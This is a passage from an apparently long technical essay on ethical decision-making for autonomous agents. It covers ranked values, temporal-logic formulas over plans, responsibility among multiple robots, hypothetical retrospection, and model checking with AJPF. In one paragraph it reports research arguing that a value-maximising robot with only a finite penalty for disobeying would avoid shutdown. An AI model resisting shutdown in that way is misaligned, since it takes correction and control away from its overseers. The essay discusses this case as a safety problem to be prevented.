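- Gφ: φ holds at every moment from now on (written □ earlier).
- Fφ: φ holds now or at some later moment.

The storeroom value is G(openA ∨ openB). If the robot blocks A and then locks B, the states are {openA, openB}, {openB} and { }. If it locks B first, the states are {openA, openB}, {openA} and { }. The formula fails on both histories because neither openA nor openB holds in the final state, and nobody has to decide which act was at fault. The medicine value is F delivered, which fails on any history that ends without a delivery. The logic can also express patterns that span several steps, such as Grandi and colleagues' example of closing external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather.

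Conditions that involve counting are still awkward to express. In a later example, Grandi, Lorini and Parker define "has at least n toys" with a formula that lists every possible group of n toys. A similar formula for keeping five of ten exits open would list 252 groups.

The designers sort the values into levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important at level 1, the reverse of Ethan's numbering. For each plan, a program finds which formulas at each level are true of the plan's history. It then compares the plans level by level, using one of the lexicographic orders described earlier.

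Grandi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. Someone is standing in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Then it can move on. The most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to be annoying. The robot's goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. Away from the theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

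| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Never be annoying | Satisfied | Violated |
| Reach the destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reach it without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

A number called the degree of morality determines where the goals rank among the values. At degree 3, the goals come last, so the robot asks. At degree 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to surgery, the goals rank above not being annoying, so the robot uses the horn. Near the theatre, it asks at both degrees, because using the horn there violates the top value. Degree 1 would put the goals above safety, so Grandi and colleagues restrict this robot to degrees 2 and 3.

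The example does not really need histories for its two ethical values. Sounding the horn annoys people, and sounding it near the theatre creates the danger, so two contextual rules would give the same verdicts. The facts "annoyed", "dangerous" and "delayed" also serve as a memory, because they become true when the robot acts and never become false again. The two exits are a better test of the method.

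Comparing two given plans is easy. A program generates both histories and checks each formula on them, in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Grandi and colleagues prove that three other questions are much harder:

- whether every possible plan violates some value
- whether a given set of values that a plan can satisfy together is as large as possible, so that adding any other value would make it impossible to satisfy
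- whether any plan up to a given length is better than the one at hand.

All three are PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. A program can answer such questions with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. The result for better plans holds only if plans can be very long. If the robot looks only a few dozen steps ahead, a program can quickly check whether a proposed plan is better. This puts the problem in NP, which researchers generally believe is easier than PSPACE, though finding a better plan may still be slow.

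Proving that the machine never takes an option worse than another it knows of needs only the easy comparison. However, the verifier now also has to trust the action theory, including its assumption that the environment is known and only the robot changes it. The formulas can also contain errors. Grandi and colleagues' printed definition of G is ¬(⊤ U φ), where ⊤ is always true, and the 2023 paper repeats it. It should be ¬(⊤ U ¬φ). Under the printed version, "never dangerous" would hold only if there were danger at every moment. Grandi and colleagues' worked example uses the intended meaning.

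Formulas over histories also don't distinguish one violation from several, as action rules can. If a robot has to sound its horn once, sounding it ten times counts as no worse, because the first time already makes G¬annoyed false. Grandi, Lorini and Parker acknowledge that the 2016 scheme can track repeated violations.

### What would have happened otherwise

Lindner and colleagues judge whole plans by established ethical principles instead of ranked values. Their utilitarian reason for not judging each action alone is that a robot could then never make things temporarily worse, even when the best outcome required it. They returned to the subject in a 2020 journal article, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

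In their 2019 model, designers give each action and each fact a moral value, which is negative if it is bad. Events outside the agent's control, such as a trolley moving down its track, happen at fixed times. A program can then test a plan against six principles:

| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
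| Utilitarian | No reachable state has a higher total value than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Every harm in the final state would remain whichever actions the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
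| Double effect | It passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, aims at something good and nothing bad, and ends with a positive total value | co-NP-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but ruling out all counterexamples may mean trying exponentially many.

To apply this to the storeroom, a designer would add a harmful fact, "sealed", that becomes true when both exits are shut. Whichever exit the robot shuts first, the deontological principle permits its plan because neither blocking A nor locking B is bad in itself. The do-no-harm principle forbids the plan in both cases because leaving out either act would have kept an exit open. The program applies this but-for test, which the ethical reasoning system HERA also uses, without identifying which action is to blame.

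Leaving out one action at a time does not always show that the robot caused the harm. Suppose exit B is out of order and the robot puts two pallets in front of exit A. If it had placed only one of them, A would still be blocked, so the program must leave out both actions to find that the robot caused the harm. The program therefore has to consider every combination of actions, and a plan of twenty actions has more than a million combinations.

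Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to two trolley cases. Diverting the trolley towards one person fails the do-no-harm and Asimovian tests but passes the rest. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley passes only the utilitarian test. Part of this difference arises because the designers scored pushing as bad in itself and pulling the lever as neutral.

The principles treat omissions differently. Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, even if the robot never delivers the medicine. The Asimovian principle forbids that omission, but it also forbids any avoidable harm, even when the only way to avoid it is to do something worse. It would rule out all three landings for the low-fuel aircraft. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines endangers infrastructure, which the aircraft could avoid by landing in the field with people. Landing there endangers people,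 which the aircraft could avoid by landing on the road.

The tests for harm also miss harm that the robot later repairs, because they check only the final state. A robot that shuts both exits for ten minutes and then reopens them passes. To fix this, Lindner and colleagues add harm facts that become true when harm occurs and stay true.

Counterfactual tests are hard to confirm outside the model. A trial can show what a plan did, but testing what each shortened version would have done would take many more trials. Lindner and colleagues also need a convention for actions that become impossible when earlier ones are removed. Their model skips such actions and continues with the rest of the plan, whereas a real robot might do something else.

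### Other agents

Now suppose one robot blocks exit A at the same moment as another locks exit B. Each sees two open exits when it acts, and neither acts after the other.

Grandi, Lorini and Parker extend the formula-based scheme to several agents who share one ranked set of values. If a central planner controls them all, a joint plan still produces a single history, and comparing two joint plans remains easy. If each agent plans for itself, one agent's plan may lead to many histories, depending on what the others do.

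Comparing plans by their best outcomes, or by their worst, can leave an agent with no reason to prefer one plan over another. In one example, any of several agents could empty a bin. The best outcome is the same whether or not a particular agent empties it, because another agent might. In another example, a childcare robot is trying to share toys between two children. Whatever the robot does, the children could act in a way that produces the worst outcome, so all its plans tie.

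Grandi, Lorini and Parker therefore consider what blame the agent risks:

- An agent risks passive blame for a value if the others might act in a way that leaves the value violated, when the agent could have saved it by choosing a different plan.
- An agent risks active blame if the value was possible to satisfy, but nothing the others do can save it once the agent follows its plan.

An agent risks passive blame if it leaves the bin alone, but not if it empties it. In the storeroom, a robot that blocks A risks passive blame because the other robot might block B, but not active blame, because the other might leave B open. The same applies to the robot at B, so the definitions cover joint harm without specifying who acts first. They also cover omissions, since a robot that recharges instead of delivering the medicine risks passive blame if nobody else delivers it.

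Judging responsibility before an event can give a different result from judging it afterwards. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) separates these two judgments and adds contributive responsibility, which roughly means belonging to a coalition that brings about an outcome. Suppose two robots each put a pallet in front of A while a third locks B. Afterwards, neither pallet robot is passively responsible, because the other's pallet would have blocked A anyway. Each is contributively responsible, because it and the robot at B were enough to shut both exits. Before the event, each pallet robot risks being passively responsible, because the other might not bring its pallet. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) extends the analysis from fixed plans to strategies.

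Anticipated blame does not depend on likelihood. In a building with ten exits, a robot that blocks one risks passive blame if other agents could block the remaining nine in the time considered, however improbable that is. A robot trying to avoid all such blame might do very little.

Checking also becomes harder when there are other agents. Comparing two known plans was the easy part for a single agent, but Grandi, Lorini and Parker prove that comparing two individual plans by their best or worst outcomes is now PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a plan risks either kind of blame. A verifier also needs a list of everything the other agents can do, and the model assumes that all of them know the exact state of the world.

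Grandi, Lorini and Parker did not work out how to rank plans by the blame they risk. Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, tested several methods and found that an obvious one can rank the worse plan higher. Suppose plan P always violates exactly one of three values, depending on what the other agent does, and plan Q always violates the two most important. P is better whatever the other agent does. But across all cases, P risks responsibility for three different violations and Q for only two, so a method that minimises this combined list ranks Q higher. The example assumes that some other plan would have saved all three values, and it ignores the values that a plan satisfies. Parker also tried minimising regret, which is based on the worst single case, and found that this too can rank a plan higher when it is worse in every case.

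Parker then simulated pairs of agents whose one-step plans had random effects on four values, with 100,000 rounds for each pairing. When both agents weighted the values identically, two that planned for the best outcome averaged 33.2 points, two that used one of the regret methods averaged 21.9, and a central planner averaged 48.5. With a partner that acted at random, the regret method scored 13.7 points, compared with 9 for planning for the best outcome. Parker calls the experiment preliminary.

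### Folding history into the context

Action rules might still work if the context includes whatever the robot needs to remember. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as events occur. For every formula over finite histories, some automaton accepts exactly the histories that satisfy it. Designers can run this automaton alongside the robot and treat its state as part of the context. An action then counts as a violation if it puts the automaton in a state from which the formula can no longer be satisfied.

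The storeroom value needs two automaton states, "intact" and "broken". The cold-weather rule about doors needs three states, "nothing to do", "door to close" and "broken". In the "door to close" state, any action other than closing the door is a violation. The delivery robot's fact "delayed" and Lindner and colleagues' harm facts also store a small amount of information about earlier events, as these states do.

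The defence works for values like these. If the agent collects violations over a whole plan, the plan gets the same label whatever order the exits are shut in, and it no longer matters which act is blamed. The rules can also count repeated violations.

The main drawback is the number of combined states. Ten values with three automaton states each can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Designers can still write the rules for one value at a time, but a model checker may have to search all the combinations.

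A single short formula can be far worse. Suppose a care robot must leave a patient for the night in a position that the patient has not been in that day. If n yes-or-no facts p₁, …, pₙ describe a position, the value is

¬F(X⊤ ∧ (p₁ ↔ F(p₁ ∧ ¬X⊤)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ F(pₙ ∧ ¬X⊤))).

X⊤ is true at every moment except the last, so the formula rules out any earlier moment that matches the last one on all n facts. The formula's length grows in proportion to n, but the automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ positions have already occurred, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of positions. It therefore needs at least 256 states for three facts, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. In the worst case, turning a formula into an automaton of this kind causes double exponential growth. For five facts, the robot could store the same information in 32 yes-or-no memory entries, one for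 each position, but a checker that had to explore every combination of entries might never finish.

The defence works poorly for "eventually deliver the medicine". Until the robot delivers it, the automaton stays in a "waiting" state from which success is always possible, so no action counts as a violation. A deadline requires a counter, with about 480 states for an eight-hour shift measured in minutes. Even then, the automaton registers the failure only at 6:00. To register it at 5:40, the rule would have to account for the length of the trip, and working out whether any plan can still succeed is itself a planning problem.

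Memory does not help when two robots shut the two exits at the same time. Each robot's history shows both exits open, so its context would have to include what the other robot is about to do.

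## Whether values can be put in one ranking

Ethan's designers have to put all their values in one ranking, with ties allowed. This is demanding, but a total order has practical advantages.

An aircraft that is running out of fuel can compare any two landings its planner returns. With four values on four separate ranks, a plan can have any one of 16 labels, and the ranking orders all 16 from best to worst. The designers can print this order and ask pilots or regulators whether they agree with it before the aircraft flies.

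The agent's choice can also be explained briefly, because it depends only on the highest rank at which two plans differ. When Drechsler and Plump's program selects lying to an attacker over revealing where someone is, its output lists priority 100, the protection of life, as the decisive level. They add that two institutions could run the same program with different priorities, and comparing the two lists could show exactly where the institutions disagree.

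The property to check is that the agent never selects a plan when it knows of a better one. Under a total order, this means that the selected plan is at least as good as every other plan the agent knows of. Under a partial order the property is weaker, because a plan also passes if the policy doesn't rank it against the alternatives. If the policy ranks nothing, the agent passes whatever it does. Verifying an agent with a partial order would therefore also require checking how much the policy ranks.

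### Priority without limit

Ethan's labels record that a value is at risk, but not how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. Suppose an aircraft has two places to land. Landing at the first will certainly destroy an empty warehouse worth £2 million, while landing at the second will damage nothing but has a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting a person. If the planner labels every risk, the first landing violates "do not damage property" and the second violates "do not harm people", so the agent chooses the first and destroys the warehouse.

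A fleet that faced this choice ten million times would destroy £20 trillion worth of warehouses to prevent one expected collision. Few people would accept that, and no regulator holds human pilots, who fly over towns every day, to such a standard.

The same labels can also give people too little protection. Suppose one landing has an even chance of hitting a person and damages nothing, while another has a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting a person and will certainly break a fence. Both violate "do not harm people", so they tie at the top rank. The second also violates "do not damage property", so the agent chooses the first, which is five million times as likely to hit a person.

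An obvious repair is to list a violation only when its probability reaches a threshold, such as one in a million. The agent then spares the warehouse and breaks the fence, as most people would want. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues describe such thresholds as the usual remedy for moral rules that would otherwise forbid any action with the slightest chance of a violation. They note that the right limit is open to debate. If it depends on how much good the action would do, the rule starts to become the weighing of harms and benefits it was supposed to replace.

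Thresholds also work badly for repeated risks. A fleet that made a million landings, each with a nine-in-ten-million chance of hitting someone, could expect about one collision, but no plan would get the label because each landing's risk is below the threshold. Risks above the threshold all get the same label, whether the chance is one in a hundred thousand or one in two.

Another repair is to compare the probabilities themselves, rank by rank. The agent would then break the fence, but it would go back to destroying the warehouse. Lower ranks would also almost never matter, because two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk to people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put equal basic liberty lexically ahead of his other principles of justice, but he warned that lower principles have no effect unless people can fully satisfy the higher ones.

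That condition helps identify where unlimited priority makes sense. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that should shut down when a person tells it to. If the penalty for disobeying is finite, a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it, and a robot that maximises value will then avoid shutdown. They therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task. This means abandoning the Archimedean property, under which enough copies of a small quantity always exceed a large one. A robot can usually obey such an instruction fully, whereas an aircraft in flight can never reduce the risk to people to exactly zero.

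### Values with no settled comparison

Some pairs of values may have no correct order. Suppose an aircraft must damage either a war memorial or the nests of a rare bird. The designers can't say that either is worse, so they give both concerns rank 3.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed testing whether two options like these are equal by making one of them slightly better. If they were equal, the improved option should now be better than the other. If people still can't choose, the options were not equal, and Raz calls them incommensurable.

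A total order cannot represent that second result. Suppose landing at the memorial would also scratch the aircraft's wing, which violates a concern of rank 1. The two landings tie at rank 3, so the scratch breaks the tie and the agent destroys the nests. A designer who thinks a scratched wing is irrelevant to a choice between a memorial and a rare bird cannot express that in the ranking.

Defenders of the ranking can reply that the aircraft has to land somewhere. If neither landing is worse, either choice is defensible, and choosing to avoid a scratched wing is better than choosing for no reason. They can also cite John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997), which argues that apparent cases of incommensurability may be cases in which it is vague which option is better. If so, designers can reasonably decide the vague cases themselves, as legislators do when they set an exact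 age of adulthood. I think the reply justifies the agent's choice better than its explanation, because the agent's records will show the memorial and the nests as equally important when nobody believed that they were.

Rankings that designers collect from the public have a related problem, because surveys often make people choose between two options even when they regard them as incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose this way can look irrational to a robot learning from the answers, because the person may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. The robot may then treat a real feature of the person's values as a mistake. This affects human control of the robot because, in their model, a robot always defers to a fully rational person but defers to a less rational one only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

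Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, allow for missing comparisons instead. In their model, a decision can be acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. When two decisions are compared by their consequences, one is acceptable only if both its good effects and its bad effects are preferable to the other's. Diverting a trolley from five people to one passes both tests, because five survivors are better than one and one death is better than five. If a decision passes only one test, both decisions are undetermined.

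This avoids inventing a comparison, but an aircraft can't use an undetermined verdict to choose where to land. A partial order over single effects also has to be extended to sets of effects, which can be done in more than one way. In an example from Bonnemains and colleagues, Sam can steal a sweet, which would make him feel guilty and get him punished. He considers the guilt proportionate to the sweet, but not the punishment. Stealing therefore meets a criterion that requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it, but fails one that requires every harm to be proportionate to some benefit. Ethan avoids choosing between such criteria by counting violations at each rank, which it can do only because every violation has a rank.

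### Overlapping contexts

Even if designers can rank the values within each context, those rankings may not combine into one. In the 2013 example from Dennis and colleagues, φ₁ has rank 1 in two overlapping contexts, but φ₂ has rank 2 in one and φ₃ has rank 2 in the other, so neither ranking compares φ₂ with φ₃. For instance, an aircraft might be landing over a nature reserve. Damage to the aircraft is φ₁, hitting runway lights is φ₂, and disturbing a seabird colony is φ₃.

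An agent that merged the two lists and compared the numbers would treat the plans as tied, but only because of how the lists happen to be numbered. If the designers added a noise limit to the landing list, between damage to the aircraft and hitting the lights, φ₂ would move up to rank 3. The agent would then disturb the birds to spare the lights, even though nobody had changed their view of how much either matters. The lists can also contradict each other if one ranks φ₁ below φ₂ and the other ranks it above. Dennis and colleagues recognised that plan selection would need new rules for both missing comparisons and conflicts.

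Their 2016 scheme avoids this problem by ranking the general values once for all contexts. Hitting the lights violates "do not damage property" and disturbing the colony violates "do not harm animals", so the agent can compare the two actions by comparing the values they violate. This works as long as designers can trace each concern to a value and accept the same ranking everywhere.

Some people may not rank their values the same way in every situation. Bonnemains and colleagues observe that someone might accept a hurt foot to stop a crystal glass from hitting the floor, but refuse to cut a finger to get a ring back. However, the injuries and the objects both differ, so a more detailed list of concerns might explain these preferences without any change of ranking.

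Designers who want priorities to vary can write rules about the priorities. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses default rules, which apply unless a stronger rule overrides them, and some of these rules set the order of the others. A rule could rank the birds above the lights whenever an aircraft is landing over a reserve. Such rules can also refer to expected outcomes, and any threshold for fulfilling an obligation becomes part of a rule's condition, where people can inspect it. This approach requires more rules. With ten contexts, each of the 45 pairs might need a decision, and more than two contexts can overlap.

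### What a tie can hide

A tie under Ethan's plan order means only that two plans have the same number of violations at every rank. The plans may be equally bad. They may also differ in a way that the labels leave out, such as the number of people at risk, or involve values that the designers could not compare and so placed at the same rank. More detailed labels would help if the labels left out a difference, but not if the values can't be compared.

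The proof doesn't help choose between the plans, since either one satisfies the property. Drechsler and Plump's program reports ties so that someone can review them, which suits decisions that can wait. But an aircraft with a few minutes of fuel may have to choose a plan before reporting the tie.

Reporting only exact ties also misses many difficult cases. The landings at the memorial and the nests tie at rank 3, but the scratched wing breaks the tie at rank 1, so the program would report nothing. To catch such cases, it would have to report whenever two different values cancel out at a high rank and a minor one settles the choice.

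### Looking back from each outcome

One alternative to a single ranking takes probability into account. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed this procedure, called hypothetical retrospection, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether the decision was justified when it was made. Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program in 2023.

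Their introductory example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, but someone who takes the apple has no such defence for missing that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin. This doesn't require working out how many apples a holiday is worth, a question that Hansson thought had no sensible answer.

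The program works as follows:

1. For each possible outcome of each action, it creates an argument that the action was acceptable.
2. It compares that outcome with every outcome of the other actions and asks whether it violated a moral principle that the other did not.
3. If so, it asks whether the action was also more likely to violate the principle. If both answers are yes, the other outcome's argument defeats this one.
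4. It adds up the probabilities of each action's undefeated outcomes and selects the action with the highest total.

The third step prevents a reasonable risk from being judged wrong just because it turned out badly. For a principle that maximises benefit, the program instead checks whether the other outcome was better and whether the other action had the higher expected benefit.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system can identify a useful book from other students' loans. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.54. The recommendation also uses the other students' data, and there is a 0.05 chance that they find out.

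| What counts | Expected benefit of recommending | Expected benefit of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Do not recommend |
| Others finding out (−1), with priority over passing (+1) | −0.05, then 0.54 | 0, then 0.30 | Do not recommend |
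| Passing (+1), and a rule against misusing data | 0.54, rule broken | 0.30, rule kept | Do not recommend |

In the last case, the program ranks the rule and the benefit equally. Every outcome of recommending breaks the rule, so recommending scores 0. Not recommending scores 0.3, because the student fails with probability 0.7 and that is the only outcome that cannot be defended.

The procedure spares the warehouse if it treats harm to people and damage to property as equally important principles. Destroying the warehouse is certain to violate a principle that the other landing would not, so it scores 0, while the other landing scores 0.9999999. But the same method gives the wrong answer about the fence. Breaking the fence scores 0 and taking an even chance of hitting a person scores 0.5, so the program takes the chance. This happens because the score reflects how often a choice would be indefensible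 but not how serious the violation would be.

Kolker and colleagues can restore the difference in seriousness with utility classes, which are groups of outcomes in strict order of importance. If harm to people is in a higher class than damage to property, the program breaks the fence, but it also destroys the warehouse. They acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however unlikely its outcomes are, and that giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday is hard to justify.

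### Ranking moral theories

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about which moral theory to apply. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extend hypothetical retrospection to this kind of disagreement and to plans with several steps. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A plan in this model specifies what to do in every state at every time.

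The designers rank moral theories instead of values. Kolker and colleagues call this ranking a weak lexicographic order, meaning that theories can share a rank. An argument based on one theory cannot defeat a plan that is better under a higher-ranked theory. The planner then minimises a plan's non-acceptability, which is the sum, over the theories, of the probability that the plan ends in an outcome objectionable under that theory.

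The test case is a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without more. His neighbour Carla has some, but she hasn't given him permission to take it and may need it herself. In a simplified version, Hal has a 0.16 chance of surviving if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting. A theory that maximises expected value therefore favours taking it, while an absolute rule against stealing favours waiting.

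The full experiment covers 200 minutes in ten-minute steps, with a chance that Hal is arrested and an option to leave money for Carla. Only Hal's welfare matters under one theory, and only Carla's under another.

| Ranking | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a rule against stealing equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
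| Hal and a rule requiring compensation equal, both above Carla | Take the insulin and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues attribute part of the drop from 0.237 to 0.147 to the compensation. But the last two rows also differ in Carla's rank, and in the first two rows, moving her below Hal alone reduces non-acceptability from 0.109 to 0. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the compensation.

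Ranking one theory above another again gives the higher one unlimited priority. If Carla comes first, Hal may not expose her to any risk, so he waits. Each ten-minute step without insulin carries a 0.6 chance of death, so his chance of surviving all 20 steps is about one in 90 million. The planner would still have him wait if taking the insulin exposed Carla to a risk of only one in ten million.

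The ranking of theories is also still total, since each theory has a number and any two numbers can be compared. Designers can give two theories the same rank either because they have no preference or because they are unsure, and the planner treats both cases the same way. When several plans are equally acceptable, an extended version of the planner chooses the one with the lowest practical cost, which is an openly non-ethical criterion.

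The method is computationally intensive. The insulin problem takes less than a tenth of a second, but it has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the number of histories a plan can produce may grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Ethical Markov decision processes

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) ranks harm above good but leaves the individual values unranked. Designers classify each value as positive, like honesty, negative, like greed, or neutral. They then specify whether each step from one state to the next promotes the value, demotes it or does neither. Promoting a positive value counts as causing good, and promoting a negative one counts as causing harm. Demoting a value undoes good or repairs harm that the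 agent caused earlier.

The agent first looks for the plans with the lowest expected value of

H − R + εR,

where H is the harm caused, R is the harm repaired and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among those plans, it chooses the one that does the most good, with a similar adjustment for good that it later undoes.

Stojanovski and colleagues illustrate this with three plans. If ε is 0.1, they compare as follows:

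| Plan | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The blue plan ranks first, although red does the most good. Without the term εR, blue and green would tie, because causing harm and then repairing it would count as being as good as never causing it.

Because the agent compares expected harm, it would accept a one-in-ten-million chance of harming a person (0.0000001) to avoid certain damage to the warehouse (1). But leaving values unranked makes them equal in practice, since each adds one to the same total. The agent would therefore also accept an even chance of hitting a person (0.5) to avoid a fence it was certain to break (1). Stojanovski and colleagues leave a hierarchy of values to future work.

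Avoiding harm also keeps unlimited priority over doing good. If one plan causes no harm and another has a one-in-ten-million chance of a minor harm, the agent must choose the first, no matter how much good the second would do.

### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump keep the total order and add ways to handle some of its weaknesses. Their proposal, Formal Raising, builds on "model raising", the idea that language models should acquire values from the start of training instead of having them added afterwards. Developers would write some of those values as properties that a computer can check, then use the results of the checks to choose actions and produce training examples. So far, Drechsler and Plump have demonstrated how it chooses between actions in a short program and have only outlined the connection to training.

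The program compares actions using the same counting rule as Ethan. For instance, serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has 40, so the program discloses confidential information when silence would cause serious harm.

Whether the program spares the warehouse depends on how someone translates the situation into yes-or-no facts. Drechsler and Plump's property for protecting life concerns "substantial danger", which amounts to a threshold. With a sensible cut-off, the program spares the warehouse and also avoids the even chance of hitting a person. But it then has the usual problems with thresholds, and the cut-off is outside the part of the system that the program checks.

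Hard rules create another kind of unlimited priority, because the program checks for violations of them before it considers any priority number. In its sample code, non-discrimination is a hard rule and the protection of life is a soft one, although life has the highest number. The program would therefore choose an action that endangers a life without discriminating over one that protects the life but discriminates. Anyone reading only the priority numbers would expect the opposite order. Drechsler and Plump's own example sets discrimination against a minor inconvenience, where the rule looks uncontroversial.

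The framework is supposed to report when every action violates a hard rule, but the comparison function in the sample code ranks such actions by their priority levels. An aircraft that has to land would need that ranking, but its operators would also need to know that it was about to break a hard rule.

A single list of priorities avoids the problem of merging lists from overlapping contexts, but it also prevents priorities from changing with the situation. It handles incomparable values no better than Ethan does. Designers must either rank them or give them the same number, and the program reports underdetermination only if the counts match at every level. Drechsler and Plump accept that a total order may be too rigid, and suggest partial orders, contextual priorities, thresholds and explicit uncertainty as possible extensions.

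## What model checking has proved about ethical choosers

Once designers have chosen a ranking, they can use a model checker to find out whether the program follows it. Since 2013, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have done this with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) for an aircraft avoiding a collision, an aircraft making an emergency landing, and two robots that try to keep people away from danger.

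### The AJPF model checker

Many model checkers work on a separate, simplified description of a program. If the description is wrong, the proof may not apply to the program. AJPF avoids this by running the program itself. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Java PathFinder uses a modified virtual machine that can return a run to an earlier point and continue it differently. The interpreters for agent languages such as Ethan are Java programs, so AJPF can run an agent inside its interpreter and read the agent's beliefs at every step.

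The verifier also writes a small Java program, called the verification environment, to stand in for the agent's surroundings. Whenever the agent checks for new information, the environment provides several possible reports, such as "intruder ahead" and "no intruder". AJPF runs the agent with one report until the program finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. It then goes back to the most recent choice with untried reports and runs the agent with one of those, repeating this until it has tried them all.

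The environment doesn't need to include physics or a theory of how other pilots behave. If the agent has three yes-or-no inputs, AJPF tries all eight combinations, including any that could never occur in reality.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. The check happens beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down. This advantage requires an agent written in a language AJPF can run, and only some of the ethical choosers were written in one.

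### An intruder on a collision course

The 2013 check by Dennis and colleagues concerns an unmanned aircraft that meets another aircraft head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps approaching. The agent has no other plan in its library and asks the planner for more. Four concerns apply, with these ranks:

- φ₁: obey the rule to turn right (2)
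- φ₂: obey the 500-foot low-flying rule (2)
- φ₃: do not collide with objects on the ground (3)
- φ₄: do not collide with aircraft (4)

The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁ |
| Return to base | φ₄ |
| Emergency landing | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ |

Under the plan order, the agent should turn left first. If that fails, it should return to base rather than land, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft but landing also risks hitting objects on the ground.

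AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs but has no vocabulary for ethics. Dennis and colleagues therefore made Ethan record three extra kinds of belief: which plans apply, which ones the agent has tried, and which concerns the selected plan violates. They also added rules for deriving a further belief, others_violate(L), which is true when every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. They could then state four properties:

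□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The last one means that whenever the agent selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan also carries that risk.

In the verification environment, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and confirmed all four properties, taking 21 to 25 seconds for each on a desktop computer.

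### A fault that the four properties would miss

Suppose a faulty agent turns left correctly, but then prefers the emergency landing to returning to base. The first property does not restrict this choice, because the landing does not violate φ₁. The other three properties require the remaining plan, returning to base, to violate something in [φ₂, φ₃, φ₄], [φ₃, φ₄] and [φ₄] respectively. Returning to base violates φ₄, which is in all three lists, so the faulty agent passes the whole check.

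An agent could try the three plans in six different orders. The properties rule out the four orders that do not start with the left turn, because any agent that risks hitting an aircraft before trying the left turn breaks the fourth property. The other two orders both satisfy the properties, but one of them is wrong.

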